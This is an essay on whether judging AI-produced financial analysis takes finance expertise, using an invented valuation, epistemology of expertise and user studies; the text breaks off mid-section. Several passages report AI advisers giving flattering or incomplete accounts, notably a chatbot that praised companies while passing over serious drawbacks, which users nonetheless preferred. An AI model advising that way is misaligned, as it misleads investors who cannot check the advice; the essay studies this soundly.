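# Is domain expertise needed to judge AI-produced financial analysis?

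## What a correct answer is in financial analysis

Financial analysis estimates what a company, a loan or a security is worth and advises someone what to do about it. Brokers publish it as equity research; banks and private equity firms use it to price deals. Until recently, people trained in finance did almost all of it. Li Jianfeng (李剑峰, 2026), in *AI是助手不是替身*, a commentary in China's Securities Times, says brokers already use generative AI extensively, from writing first drafts of research reports to building valuation models. A person or a program has to judge whether the results are good. It isn't obvious that a human evaluator needs domain expertise, meaning knowledge of finance that comes from training and practice, as distinct from general intelligence or skill with AI. Whether they do depends largely on what makes an analysis correct, and even a very short one contains claims that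 are correct in quite different ways.

Here is an invented note, of a kind that an AI system can write in seconds, about a company that does not exist:

> Calder Pumps reported revenue of $800 million for 2025. Adjusted operating profit was $110 million, or 13.75% of revenue. We use a cost of capital of 8.5% and long-run growth of 2.5%. We expect free cash flow of $60 million in 2026. After subtracting net debt of $200 million, each of the 40 million shares is worth $20, compared with a price of $16. We rate the shares a buy.

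The revenue is a reported figure, the adjusted profit is a calculation, the two percentages in the third sentence are assumptions, the $60 million is a forecast, and the last word is a recommendation.

### Five kinds of claim

The revenue is correct if it matches Calder's annual filing. Anyone who can open the filing can check it the same day, and so can a program. The filing provides a ground truth, an answer against which an evaluator can mark others right or wrong. Revenue is harder to check for private companies. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 21 private equity and investment banking assignments, each with an average of 19 files, which often conflict. In the paper's sample task, the analyst has to reconcile last year's revenue across ledgers, registers and emails before starting any valuation.

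The 13.75% comes from dividing 110 by 800, but the 110 depends on how operating profit is defined. Suppose Calder's operating profit under the accounting rules was $98 million, after a $12 million charge for closing a plant. One analyst adds the $12 million back, because the closure has little to do with how well the pump business runs, and gets $110 million. Another sees that Calder also closed a plant in 2024, treats closures as a regular cost of Calder's business, and stays at $98 million. *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), staff guidance from the SEC, the US markets regulator, is consistent with both approaches, though it was written for companies rather than analysts. Under the guidance, a company may not describe a charge as non-recurring if it had a similar one within the previous two years. It may still adjust for the charge if the result isn't misleading, but leaving out normal,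 recurring cash costs can be misleading. Whether a cost is normal depends on the company's circumstances. Deciding whether to add back the $12 million therefore takes some knowledge of the business, although anyone can check the arithmetic.

No filing contains the 8.5% cost of capital or the 2.5% long-run growth rate. Competent analysts choose different values, so an evaluator can only judge whether a value lies in a sensible range. Some ranges have a clear upper limit. Long-run growth of 8% would be wrong, because a company whose cash flow grew faster than the economy forever would end up larger than the economy. Within the range, later evidence won't show which value was correct, since even in 2030 nobody will be able to look up what Calder's cost of capital was in 2025.

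When Calder publishes its 2026 accounts in early 2027, a clerk can check the forecast by comparing the cash flow with $60 million, provided the forecaster defined free cash flow in advance. The term usually means cash from operations minus capital spending, but the SEC staff warn that it has no uniform definition, so a forecaster who didn't fix one has some room to argue afterwards. A miss may also reflect a flood at the factory rather than poor analysis.

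"Buy" is the hardest answer to grade. Suppose the shares rise 10% in a year while the market rises 15%. The buyer made money but would have made more by buying the whole market. For this reason, FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a rule from the body that oversees US brokers, requires firms to define each rating, including its time horizon and any benchmark behind it. The rating can then be graded against that benchmark, but not against what the investor would otherwise have done with the money, because no record of that exists. The problem is clearer in deals. The model solution to the *DeepFinance* sample task is to offer $50.8 million in cash and refuse the later payment that the seller wants. Once the buyer makes that offer, no one can learn how an offer that included the later payment would have turned out.

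*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mechanical quantities from judgement quantities. A mechanical quantity has one checkable answer, so a historical figure must match its source and a balance sheet must balance. Competent analysts may differ on a judgement quantity, such as a growth rate, a profit margin five years out or a target price. Calder's revenue is mechanical, its cost of capital is a judgement, and its adjusted profit becomes mechanical once someone has fixed the definition.

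### How assumptions become a price

The $20 comes from a discounted cash flow valuation, or DCF. Damodaran (2022), a finance professor at New York University whose teaching slides set the method out, starts from the idea that an asset is worth the cash it will produce over its life, less something for the wait and the risk. In practice an analyst goes through four steps:

1. Forecast the cash that the business will produce in each of the next few years, after its running costs, taxes and investment but before any payment to lenders.
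2. Reduce each year's sum by the discount rate, once for every year of waiting. At 8.5%, $60 million a year from now is worth $55.3 million today, and $60 million five years from now is worth $39.9 million.
3. Put a single figure, the terminal value, on all the years after the last forecast, and discount that too.
4. Add everything up, subtract the company's debt, and divide by the number of shares.

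The third step needs a shortcut, because nobody can forecast each year for ever. If cash grows at a constant rate, each year's discounted sum equals the one before multiplied by (1 + growth) / (1 + discount rate). As long as growth is below the discount rate these sums shrink, and the endless series adds up to

value = next year's cash / (discount rate − growth)

The Calder note applies this formula from the first year. Dividing $60 million by 0.06 gives $1,000 million. Subtracting $200 million of debt leaves $800 million, or $20 for each of the 40 million shares.

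The discount rate in such a valuation is normally the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the yearly return that a company's lenders and shareholders require, averaged according to how much of the funding each group supplies. In one AI-built model that Lu and colleagues reproduce, shareholders supply 85.4% of the funding and require 9.75%, while lenders supply 14.6% at 3.6% after tax, which averages to 8.85%. The lenders' rate is set by contract, but the analyst has to estimate the shareholders' rate, which has the larger weight in the average.

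Because the formula divides by a small difference, modest changes in either assumption move the answer a long way. With Calder's cash, debt and share count held fixed, the value per share comes out as follows:

| Discount rate | Growth 2.0% | Growth 2.5% | Growth 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0% | $25.00 | $28.33 | $32.50 |
| 8.5% | $18.08 | $20.00 | $22.27 |
| 10.0% | $13.75 | $15.00 | $16.43 |

The arithmetic is right in all nine cells. At a share price of $16, changing the discount rate by 1.5 points to 10% reverses the recommendation, with growth kept at the note's 2.5%. That change is about the median gap Lu and colleagues found between the rates two professionals used to value the same company. The plant closure matters nearly as much. If closures cost Calder $12 million in a typical year, or $9 million after tax at 25%, and the forecast left them out, then next year's cash is $51 million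 and a share is worth $16.25.

Some questions in a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation have a definite right answer, but it takes knowledge of finance to spot a wrong one. Cash that belongs to lenders and shareholders together should be discounted at the cost of capital, and cash left over for shareholders alone at the return they require. Damodaran gives a worked example in which using the wrong rate and forgetting to subtract the debt puts the shareholders' stake at $1,613, which is $540 too much. The arithmetic in such a valuation can be correct throughout, so someone who checked it with a calculator but knew no finance would pass it.

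### When every checkable figure is right

Suppose that two-fifths of Calder's cash comes from one water utility's pipe replacement programme, which ends in 2028, and that the note doesn't mention this. An evaluator who checks the revenue, debt and share count against the filing and redoes the arithmetic will find no mistake, and 2.5% looks like a cautious growth rate. But if cash falls by two-fifths in 2029 and grows at 2.5% from there, a share is worth about $11.60. To catch the omission, an evaluator has to think to ask who Calder's customers are.

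Lu and colleagues give a real case that is less clear-cut. The model with the 8.85% rate is a valuation of Emerson, an industrial manufacturer, built by the best-scoring AI agent in their test. The balance sheet balances in all five forecast years, the cash in one statement matches the cash in the next, and nearly 98% of the forecast cells hold live formulas. The model values a share at $99.13, when the market price was $135.20, and 74.2% of the company's value comes from the terminal period, which is valued with the formula above. Its only table of alternatives varies the discount rate and the growth rate, which was the example in the agent's instructions. The table doesn't test what would happen if Emerson sold fewer products or had to cut prices. None of this proves that $99.13 is wrong, but the mechanical checks don't test whether it is.

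*DeepFinance* describes cases where agents applied the right method to clearly wrong inputs. In a lending task, they correctly followed the steps for calculating how much a company could borrow, but started from the wrong earnings subtotal. In another task, they applied every payment cap and milestone rule to a drug royalty forecast that omitted an entire sales channel. Hahn and colleagues contrast this with software, where passing its tests largely shows that a program works. They argue that finance has no such test suite, and that two analysts can arrive at identical numbers even when one of them has the assumptions completely wrong.

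### Expert review and outcome tracking

There are two broad ways to judge the parts of a financial analysis that arithmetic can't check. In expert review, a qualified person reads the analysis and decides whether the reasoning is sound. In outcome tracking, someone later compares the analysis with actual earnings, prices or returns. Regulators ask for both. FINRA requires a "reasonable basis" for any recommendation or price target, which a reader can judge on the day of publication. Once a rating or target is a year old, FINRA also requires a chart of the share price marked with the firm's past ratings and targets. The committee that approves an analyst's pay each year must consider both the quality of the research and how the recommended securities performed.

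Expert review is quick enough to stop a bad note before anyone trades on it, but it doesn't show whether the analysis experts approve of is right more often, or what to conclude when two experts disagree. Outcome tracking doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but its results arrive late, and share prices move for so many reasons that a good result may be luck. For example, Calder's $60 million could come in exactly and its shares could reach $20 in 2027, even with the utility's programme still due to end in 2028. *Herculean* (2026), a test in which AI agents write market reports and rate assets, graded the reports separately because the returns on a portfolio built from the ratings captured the ratings' consequences but didn't directly assess the reports behind them.

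In October 2026, East Money reported in *中证协报告* (东方财富网, 2026) that the Securities Association of China had barred analysts from directly adopting AI-generated data, views, market projections and research conclusions without verification. Analysts can check data against a source before publication, but the outcome of a market projection doesn't exist yet, so verifying one can only mean that someone competent has examined the reasoning.

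### The terms of grading

Researchers who test AI systems on hundreds of tasks can't discuss each answer at length, so they turn expert review into a procedure. The simplest tool is a reference answer, which someone, usually a professional, writes in advance for graders to use as a key. The one for the *DeepFinance* sample task is a nine-sheet workbook that gives a price of $50.803 million. It can be this precise partly because the task includes a pricing framework for deciding which customer programmes count towards lasting profit. A rule like this makes a figure that would otherwise need judgement almost mechanical to calculate. Without such a rule, a reference answer is one analyst's opinion. When Lu and colleagues marked professionals' models against one another, they could count the disagreements but could not tell which model was correct.

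A rubric is a written list of criteria, each scored separately. *DeepFinance* uses an average of 84 criteria per task and sorts them into output, workflow and judgement, so an agent can earn credit for finding the right evidence even if its final number is wrong. Experts write many rubrics, and *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports confirmed errors in expert rubrics that serve as ground truth.

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a rubric. The judge in Lu and colleagues' study reads the workbook and memo, scores each of 23 criteria 0, 1 or 2, and must cite the cells that support its score. It scores each criterion five times, and the majority score is final. It gave the Emerson model's table of alternatives a 0 all five times.

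With several graders, human or machine, one can measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often they independently reach the same verdict. The raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two analysts each read the same 100 AI-written notes and each passes 80. They both pass 70 and both fail 10, so they agree on 80 notes out of 100. But two people who passed 80% of notes at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the graders cover:

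kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each judged whether research reports met particular criteria. They agreed 81.1% of the time, almost the same as in the example, but their average kappa was higher, at 0.62, because chance alone would have produced agreement only about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to the alpha investors use to measure performance, makes a similar correction for any number of graders and can be calculated even when some grades are missing.

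Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures whether graders are right. Four AI judges in *FinProBench* (2026) reached 89.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.76 on whether financial work met its criteria. If all four had missed the end of Calder's utility programme, their shared mistake would have counted as agreement.

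## When outsiders can judge specialists, and when specialists can judge

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, poses a more exact problem, in which a novice has to decide which of two people to believe when both claim to be experts and they disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none they'd rely on, and can't become an expert before deciding. An investor with two AI-written notes on Calder Pumps, one rating the shares a buy and the other a sell, is in this position.

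Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and can work out true answers to new questions in it. In a weaker sense, an expert is anyone who knows the existing evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it, even if their own conclusions are wrong. A language model trained on decades of financial writing probably qualifies in the weaker sense, but the investor wants to know whether its conclusions are right.

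Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't assess whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. Much of what an expert says is esoteric. For example, Calder's revenue is exoteric and its 8.5% cost of capital is esoteric.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. He wrote the list for human experts, whereas an AI analyst can produce fluent arguments about anything, has no reputation to lose and may have no track record.

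A novice can't assess most of the premises in experts' arguments, so Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. From a language model, they are almost no evidence of knowledge. The finance professor Pawan Jain, writing in Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, points out that a chatbot's answer can be worded perfectly and still be wrong about someone's taxes, which depend on details the user was never asked for. Goldman's first sign is also less reliable with a language model, because it relies on the less knowledgeable side running out of answers, and a model can always produce another one.

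Agreement helps only if the second opinion could have come out differently when the first was wrong. Goldman shows this with probabilities, and invented figures make the point concrete. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 90% of sound notes and 30% of flawed ones. Its approval is three times as likely for a sound note, so a reader who started at even odds should now be 75% confident. A second approval multiplies the odds by a further ratio:

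P(second approves, given that the first did and the note is sound) / P(second approves, given that the first did and the note is flawed)

For an independent reviewer with the same error rates, this ratio is also 3, and confidence rises to 90%. If the second reviewer copies the first, both probabilities are 1 and confidence stays at 75%. If the two models learned from similar text and share blind spots, the second might approve 95% of the sound notes the first approved and 80% of the flawed ones, which would raise confidence to only 78%. Asking one model five times is probably closer to this case than to independence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's general principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing, and objects to an assumption in the formal argument for it. The multiplication above is ordinary probability, though, and a firm could estimate the rates by giving both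 reviewers notes with known flaws.

In Goldman's account, credentials are also a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods those experts consider fundamental. But when Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions, the experts were consistent about who was good, yet their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance. For an AI analyst, the closest equivalent of a credential is an exam result or a benchmark score. This at least measures performance, but it carries over to new work only if the work resembles the test, and Jain warns that AI is reliable on common cases and unreliable on unusual ones.

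On interests, Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer-drug studies in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI analyst seems to have an advantage over a broker's analyst because it has no bonus and no banking client to please, but its maker does have interests. Jain argues that when a tool earns its revenue by holding users' attention, there is a commercial reason to make it sound confident. A human analyst's signature is also weak evidence that somebody checked the work, because a careless note may damage the analyst's reputation later. An AI analyst has no reputation to lose, so its work lacks that evidence.

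Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of all, because a statement that only specialists can assess today may be one that anyone can check later. Few people now could say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A forecaster who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't, and a novice can recognize this without having that knowledge. The method works best for questions with many possible answers, such as which of thousands of medicines will cure a patient, because a lucky guess is unlikely. "Buy" or "sell" is much easier to get right by luck. Track records are also harder to use for an AI analyst because its developer may replace the underlying model before its first annual forecasts fall due. Goldman allows that people trained by a proven expert inherit some credibility. The case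 for extending this to a new model from the same developer is weaker, because retraining can change how a model handles the tasks on which the old one earned its record.

### Advice the buyer can't judge afterwards

For some services, outsiders can never check whether the specialist was right. Shoppers can judge clothes by looking at them and wine by drinking it, two examples from Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods*. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a class called credence goods, whose quality buyers often can't judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. If a garage replaces an engine that only needed an adjustment, the car runs and the owner can't tell that the replacement was unnecessary.

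*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways a specialist can fail a customer. The specialist may do too little for the problem, do more than it needs, or charge for work they never did. An AI analyst would be doing too little if it valued Calder at ten times its profit when the case called for a customer-by-customer forecast. The result would look finished to a reader who didn't know the forecast was necessary.

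Some evidence suggests that knowledgeable buyers do better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Informed patients may turn down operations they don't need, or surgeons may not suggest them to such patients, and the figure doesn't show which. Only the first explanation bears on whether an expert reader would catch an AI system's mistakes.

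Financial advice is a credence good because an adviser usually knows more than the client about how well a product suits them, and the client may never find out. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an undercover study of life insurance agents in India, who commonly recommended whatever raised their commission and made suitable recommendations as little as 5% of the time. Software that earns no commission removes that motive, but the client is no better informed. Jain gives the example of Suzy, a 63-year-old who asks a chatbot when to start drawing her US state pension. The advice may overlook her spouse's poor health or lead to higher medical premiums two years later, and she may never learn that another choice would have been better.

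Company analysis is only partly a credence good. An investor can eventually check the $60 million cash forecast for Calder against the actual result, but will always have to take the 8.5% on trust. A rise in the share price is also weaker evidence of good analysis than a running engine is of a good car repair.

### Where experience turns into skill

If outsiders can't judge an analyst, the natural step is to ask another specialist. How much that helps depends on what specialists have had a chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, came to this from opposite directions: Kahneman had spent a career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were very good. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. Both concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

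- The environment is regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes.
- The person has had long practice in it, with feedback that is quick and clear.

A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a fire commander who misreads them soon finds out. Kahneman and Klein argue that there are almost no valid cues for predicting how an individual stock will do, because its price would already reflect any useful public information. They also see almost no valid cues for long-term political forecasts. Confidence doesn't separate good intuitions from bad ones, since people without skill also feel sure.

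*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different occupations. In the evidence Shanteau reviewed, accountants, insurance analysts, astronomers and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges performed poorly. Auditors appeared on both lists. They may be good with hard data, such as the money that customers owe a company, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed in this way. In their example from finance, an analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap.

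Applied to the parts of a valuation, the two conditions lead to the following predictions:

| Task | Reliable cues | Feedback | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling accounts | Many, because written rules fix the treatment | Quick: totals fail to match | High |
| Building a valuation model | Many, because some steps are simply wrong | Fairly quick, from colleagues | Fairly high |
| Forecasting next year's cash flow | Some | Yearly, mixed with luck | Moderate |
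| Choosing a cost of capital | Accepted methods only | None from outcomes | Knowledge of convention |
| Forecasting the share price | Almost none | Plentiful but noisy | Little or none |

Analysts get feedback on their models from senior colleagues, so it teaches them what the profession accepts. An experienced reviewer may therefore share the profession's mistakes.

High skill also doesn't mean that a specialist adds much. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* hypothesizes that experts outperform novices most on moderately structured problems and least at the two extremes. In its experiment, which used a fairly ill-structured problem, the experts picked fewer but more telling pieces of information than the novices and judged more accurately. In a valuation, one extreme is checking that the balance sheet balances, which a program can do, and the other is predicting next quarter's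 share price, which hardly anyone can do. A specialist should be most useful in between, for instance in deciding which profit figure to start from or asking who Calder's customers are.

Years in finance may be a poor measure of the skill needed to judge a particular analysis. Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, notes that studies of experienced auditors had mixed results, possibly because researchers hadn't considered what knowledge each task needed and when auditors normally acquire it. A specialist in bank lending might not notice that a drug royalty forecast omits a sales channel.

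### Professionals against laypeople

The more pessimistic half of the prediction has been easier to test because stock forecasts can be scored. Hemlin (2016) had professional and non-professional investors predict three-month returns and volatility for indices and sectors of the Swedish stock exchange. The professionals predicted returns less accurately than the non-professionals, and less accurately than chance. Hemlin cites an earlier study with this pattern, Törngren and Montgomery's *Worse than Chance?* (2004), which compared professionals and laypeople.

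The professionals' below-chance results are odd, because someone with no useful information should do about as well as a coin flip. The most likely explanation is that many of them relied on the same beliefs about the market, and those beliefs failed in the months tested. If so, their forecasts weren't independent, and testing a hundred professionals was closer to running one test than a hundred. The results are good evidence that professionals had no edge in predicting returns, but weak evidence that training makes people worse at it.

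Results with real money are similar. ScienceNordic's *Average Swedes can do as well as financial experts* describes a study of the tax records of 218 Swedish mutual fund managers. The managers' own stock picks earned neither more nor less than those of investors of similar age, income and education. The managers also traded much too often, as other investors did.

Tetlock's 2005 study of political and economic forecasting extends the finding beyond markets. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, fifteen years of data showed that highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because long-term history is too complex for anyone to predict. Estimating a pump maker's cash flow next year is a very different task, so Tetlock's result supports the bottom row of the table more than the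 middle one.

*Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* goes too far in claiming that expert judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or than chance. Poker is full of uncertainty, yet Kahneman and Klein count it among the games where skill reliably improves a player's bets.

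These studies tested whether professionals could produce a correct forecast, whereas an evaluator has to judge someone else's. An analyst with no idea where Calder's shares will be in March can still see that a valuation uses the wrong discount rate for its cash flows. Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuition, and a reviewer who works through a model slowly with the filings open relies on it less. The poor record in stock forecasting is therefore a reason to ignore a specialist's hunch that a price target will be reached, but not their objection to the calculation behind it.

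### The case for doing without expertise

An evaluator might not need to know finance at all, because judging an answer is often much easier than finding it. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle in which people look for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. In chess, weaker grandmasters can follow a champion's idea once someone leads them through it, even if they would never have found it themselves. On this view, an intelligent reader could assess a valuation that they couldn't have built.

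People can check the answer to the word puzzle because they already know the phrases that make "sky" correct. A lay reader doesn't have the equivalent knowledge for a valuation, such as which discount rate belongs with which cash flow. People also skip checks they could easily do. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20, and the right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton got this wrong, as did around 90% at some less selective ones. Evidently, general intelligence doesn't guarantee that someone will check a plausible answer.

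Omissions are even harder to catch. A reader can check a stated figure by looking it up, but to check that a note has left out nothing important, they have to work out what it should have contained, which means redoing much of the analysis. A novice who read about the end of Calder's utility programme would understand it at once, but nothing in the note would lead them to look for it.

Tracing sources is a more practical proposal. If every number links to a page in a filing, a reader with no training can confirm that the AI system didn't make it up, one of several checks that need no specialist. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's paper opens with a similar case, the old advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The part shows that the mechanic replaced something, but only someone who can inspect it for a defect can tell whether the repair was necessary. Likewise,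 a link to a filing shows that the figure exists, but not that it was the right one to use. The agents in Hahn and colleagues' lending task started from the wrong earnings subtotal, and they could have cited it accurately.

The most promising option is to set rival arguments against each other. An investor can ask a second AI system to criticise the Calder note. If it replies that two-fifths of the cash comes from a programme ending in 2028 and cites the page, the investor can confirm this in the filing. The criticism turns an omission that only a specialist was likely to notice into a claim that anyone can check. For this kind of flaw, a good critic may do much of what an expert reader would do, provided it doesn't miss the same things as the first system.

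It helps much less when the dispute is about judgement. Suppose the second system argues for a cost of capital of 10% and the first defends 8.5%. Both cite comparable companies and answer every objection, so Goldman's test of who runs out of replies gives no result. No page in a filing settles the matter either. Since the choice of rate reverses the recommendation, the investor still doesn't know whether to buy.

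## Experiments on who notices weak AI analysis

Researchers have given AI-written analysis and advice to students, investors and working professionals, and the results depend heavily on the task. Someone reading the Calder note could compare it with another note and pick the better one, find a mistake in it, or predict what the shares will do next. In the experiments, being good at one of these tasks often didn't mean being good at the others, so a study of which text people prefer is weak evidence of whether they would catch an error.

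### GPT-4 against professional analysts

The most direct comparison of readers with different amounts of domain expertise had only thirteen participants. In *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?*, Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025) recruited eight students who had studied finance but never worked in it, and five part-time PhD students who had each worked in finance for over five years. All thirteen got full marks on a financial literacy test, so the study compares classroom knowledge with professional practice and includes no one without knowledge of finance.

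Each round concerned one company's earnings call, in which managers present results to analysts. Participants read a neutral summary of the call, with the company's name removed, and predicted whether the shares would rise or fall over three trading days. Then they read an opinionated document about the same call and predicted again. Professional analysts wrote some of these documents, and GPT-4 wrote the others, following instructions to argue for or against the shares as either a financial analyst or a stock promoter. Participants who got most of their predictions right earned 3,000 yen an hour instead of 2,000.

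They also scored each opinionated document from 1 to 5:

| Readers | Document | Convincing | Logical | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | GPT-4 analysis | 4.13 | 4.02 | 4.06 |
| Students | Analyst's report | 3.22 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Professionals | GPT-4 analysis | 2.80 | 3.04 | 2.84 |
| Professionals | Analyst's report | 3.48 | 3.61 | 3.65 |

The two groups had opposite preferences. The gap was widest among the three professionals with more than ten years' experience, who rated GPT-4's analysis 2.46 for usefulness and the analysts' reports 3.97.

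Participants' written reasons suggest why. The professionals looked for results that differed from what the market had expected, and the analysts' reports pointed these out. The students were more impressed by a rise in earnings per share since the previous quarter, which GPT-4 tended to emphasise. The professionals had good reason, since a share price should already reflect a rise that everyone expected. However, some of the difference in quality may come from the information each writer had, because GPT-4 worked from the transcript of the call, while a professional analyst would normally know the market's forecasts too. The professionals may also have liked the analysts' reports because they were used to the format.

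The students and professionals predicted prices about equally well. After the neutral summaries, the students were right 61.2% of the time and the professionals 61.3%. After the opinionated documents, the students were right 45.8% of the time and the professionals 44.7%. The professionals' preference for the analysts' reports evidently didn't make them better forecasters, which is what Kahneman and Klein would expect. With only 75 cases, though, the study could easily have missed a real gap of several points.

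The professionals' accuracy fell by 16.6 points, which is a large drop given that they changed their predictions after only roughly a quarter of the documents. Each prediction was either up or down, so every change went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For accuracy to fall that far, about four in five changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The way the researchers chose the cases probably explains part of this. They couldn't test all 234 earnings calls on people, so they first ran a forecasting program on each summary, with and without the opinionated document, and kept the 75 cases in which the document changed the program's prediction. Documents chosen this way tend to argue against whatever the summary suggested, and readers who went by the summary were right more often than not. Randomly chosen documents would probably have misled readers less.

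Although the professionals had a low opinion of GPT-4's writing, they still changed their predictions after reading 14% of its positive analyses and 17% of its negative ones. When GPT-4 wrote as a stock promoter, these figures rose to 32% and 36%, compared with 28% for analysts' reports. It isn't clear how the professionals rated the promotional texts, because the paper gives the same scores for all five of them as for the three most experienced, presumably by mistake.

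As a group, the professionals preferred the analysts' reports, but they often disagreed about individual documents. Agreement between their scores (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77 for grammar but 0.39 for logic, 0.32 for convincingness and 0.17 for usefulness. Takayanagi and colleagues recruited all five professionals through a university and used a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The study is reasonable evidence that practice changes what people look for in an analysis, but much weaker evidence that professionals in general would rate a 2026 model's work below an analyst's.

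### Advisers that people like

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether laypeople's preferences match the quality of the financial advice chatbots give them. Each of the 64 participants, all interested in investing, played an investor from a short story, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends. A chatbot interviewed the participant about what they wanted and then discussed four companies, one at a time. The participant then ranked the four companies.

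A financial expert had already scored each company by how many of the investor's three requirements it met. The "correct" ranking therefore reflected how well each company suited that investor, regardless of how its shares later performed. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

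In one half of the study, 31 participants with usable data each tried two chatbots, one instructed to be extroverted and the other conscientious. The average correlation was 0.12 after talking to the extroverted chatbot and 0.26 after the conscientious one. In the transcripts, the extroverted chatbot focused on each company's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. Participants nevertheless said they were more willing to use it, by 5.46 to 4.89 on a seven-point scale. They rated the two about equally for usefulness and knowledge.

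The result is uncertain because only 31 people took part, each ranking four companies, and the paper reports no significance test for the gap in guidance. Firmer evidence comes from the other half of the study, in which one chatbot used what it had learned in the interview and the other didn't. When the interview had captured most of the investor's requirements, the correlation was 0.48 with the personalised chatbot and 0.11 with the generic one, a statistically significant difference. Yet participants in these cases rated the two chatbots' knowledge almost equally, at 5.86 and 5.81. When the interview had gone wrong, the personalised chatbot did harm, and the correlation fell to −0.23.

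Both chatbots ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was well behind the best in 2025. A stronger model would give better advice, but it wouldn't make users better at noticing poor advice. Some users in the study confused growth shares with value shares, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't tell whether a company suited their investor.

Using a chatbot may also make people overrate their own ability to read accounts. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, asked 264 accounting students to answer questions about two companies' results. One group typed questions to a chatbot, another read the same AI-written answers on a static page, and a third worked without AI. Afterwards the students rated how well they could analyse another company without help, on a scale from 1 to 11, and took a ten-question quiz on what they'd read:

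| Group | Rating of own ability | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 6.69 | 6.05 |
| Static AI answers | 6.22 | 6.65 |
| No AI | 6.11 | 4.62 |

AI helped both groups that had it, but the students who typed their questions learned less than those who only read the answers, and rated themselves more highly. The effect on self-ratings is small and not well established. In a second experiment, with 120 students, it was about the same size but only borderline significant. In a third, with 389 online investors, it was weak for harder questions and absent for easier ones.

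All the AI answers in Croom's experiments were meant to be accurate, so students had no errors to find. The results are instead relevant to choosing an evaluator. A firm that asks its staff whether they feel able to check AI analysis will get less reliable answers from those who have just spent an hour discussing accounts with a chatbot.

### A mistake that anyone could calculate

The experiments so far had no ground truth apart from short-term price moves, which are mostly noise, and an expert's opinion of what suited an invented investor. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built a choice with one right answer. In April and May 2026, online participants decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index:

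- Provider A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B took 6 units from each contribution and 3% of the final value.

The index grows or shrinks by the same factor under either provider, so only the fees matter. For a contribution of x, the comparison is between

(x − 2) × 0.91 and (x − 6) × 0.97

A is better for contributions below about 66.7 units, and B is better above that, whatever the market does. From a contribution of 45 units, A leaves 39.1 to grow and B leaves 37.8. Anyone who understands the fees can check this with a calculator, without any other knowledge of finance.

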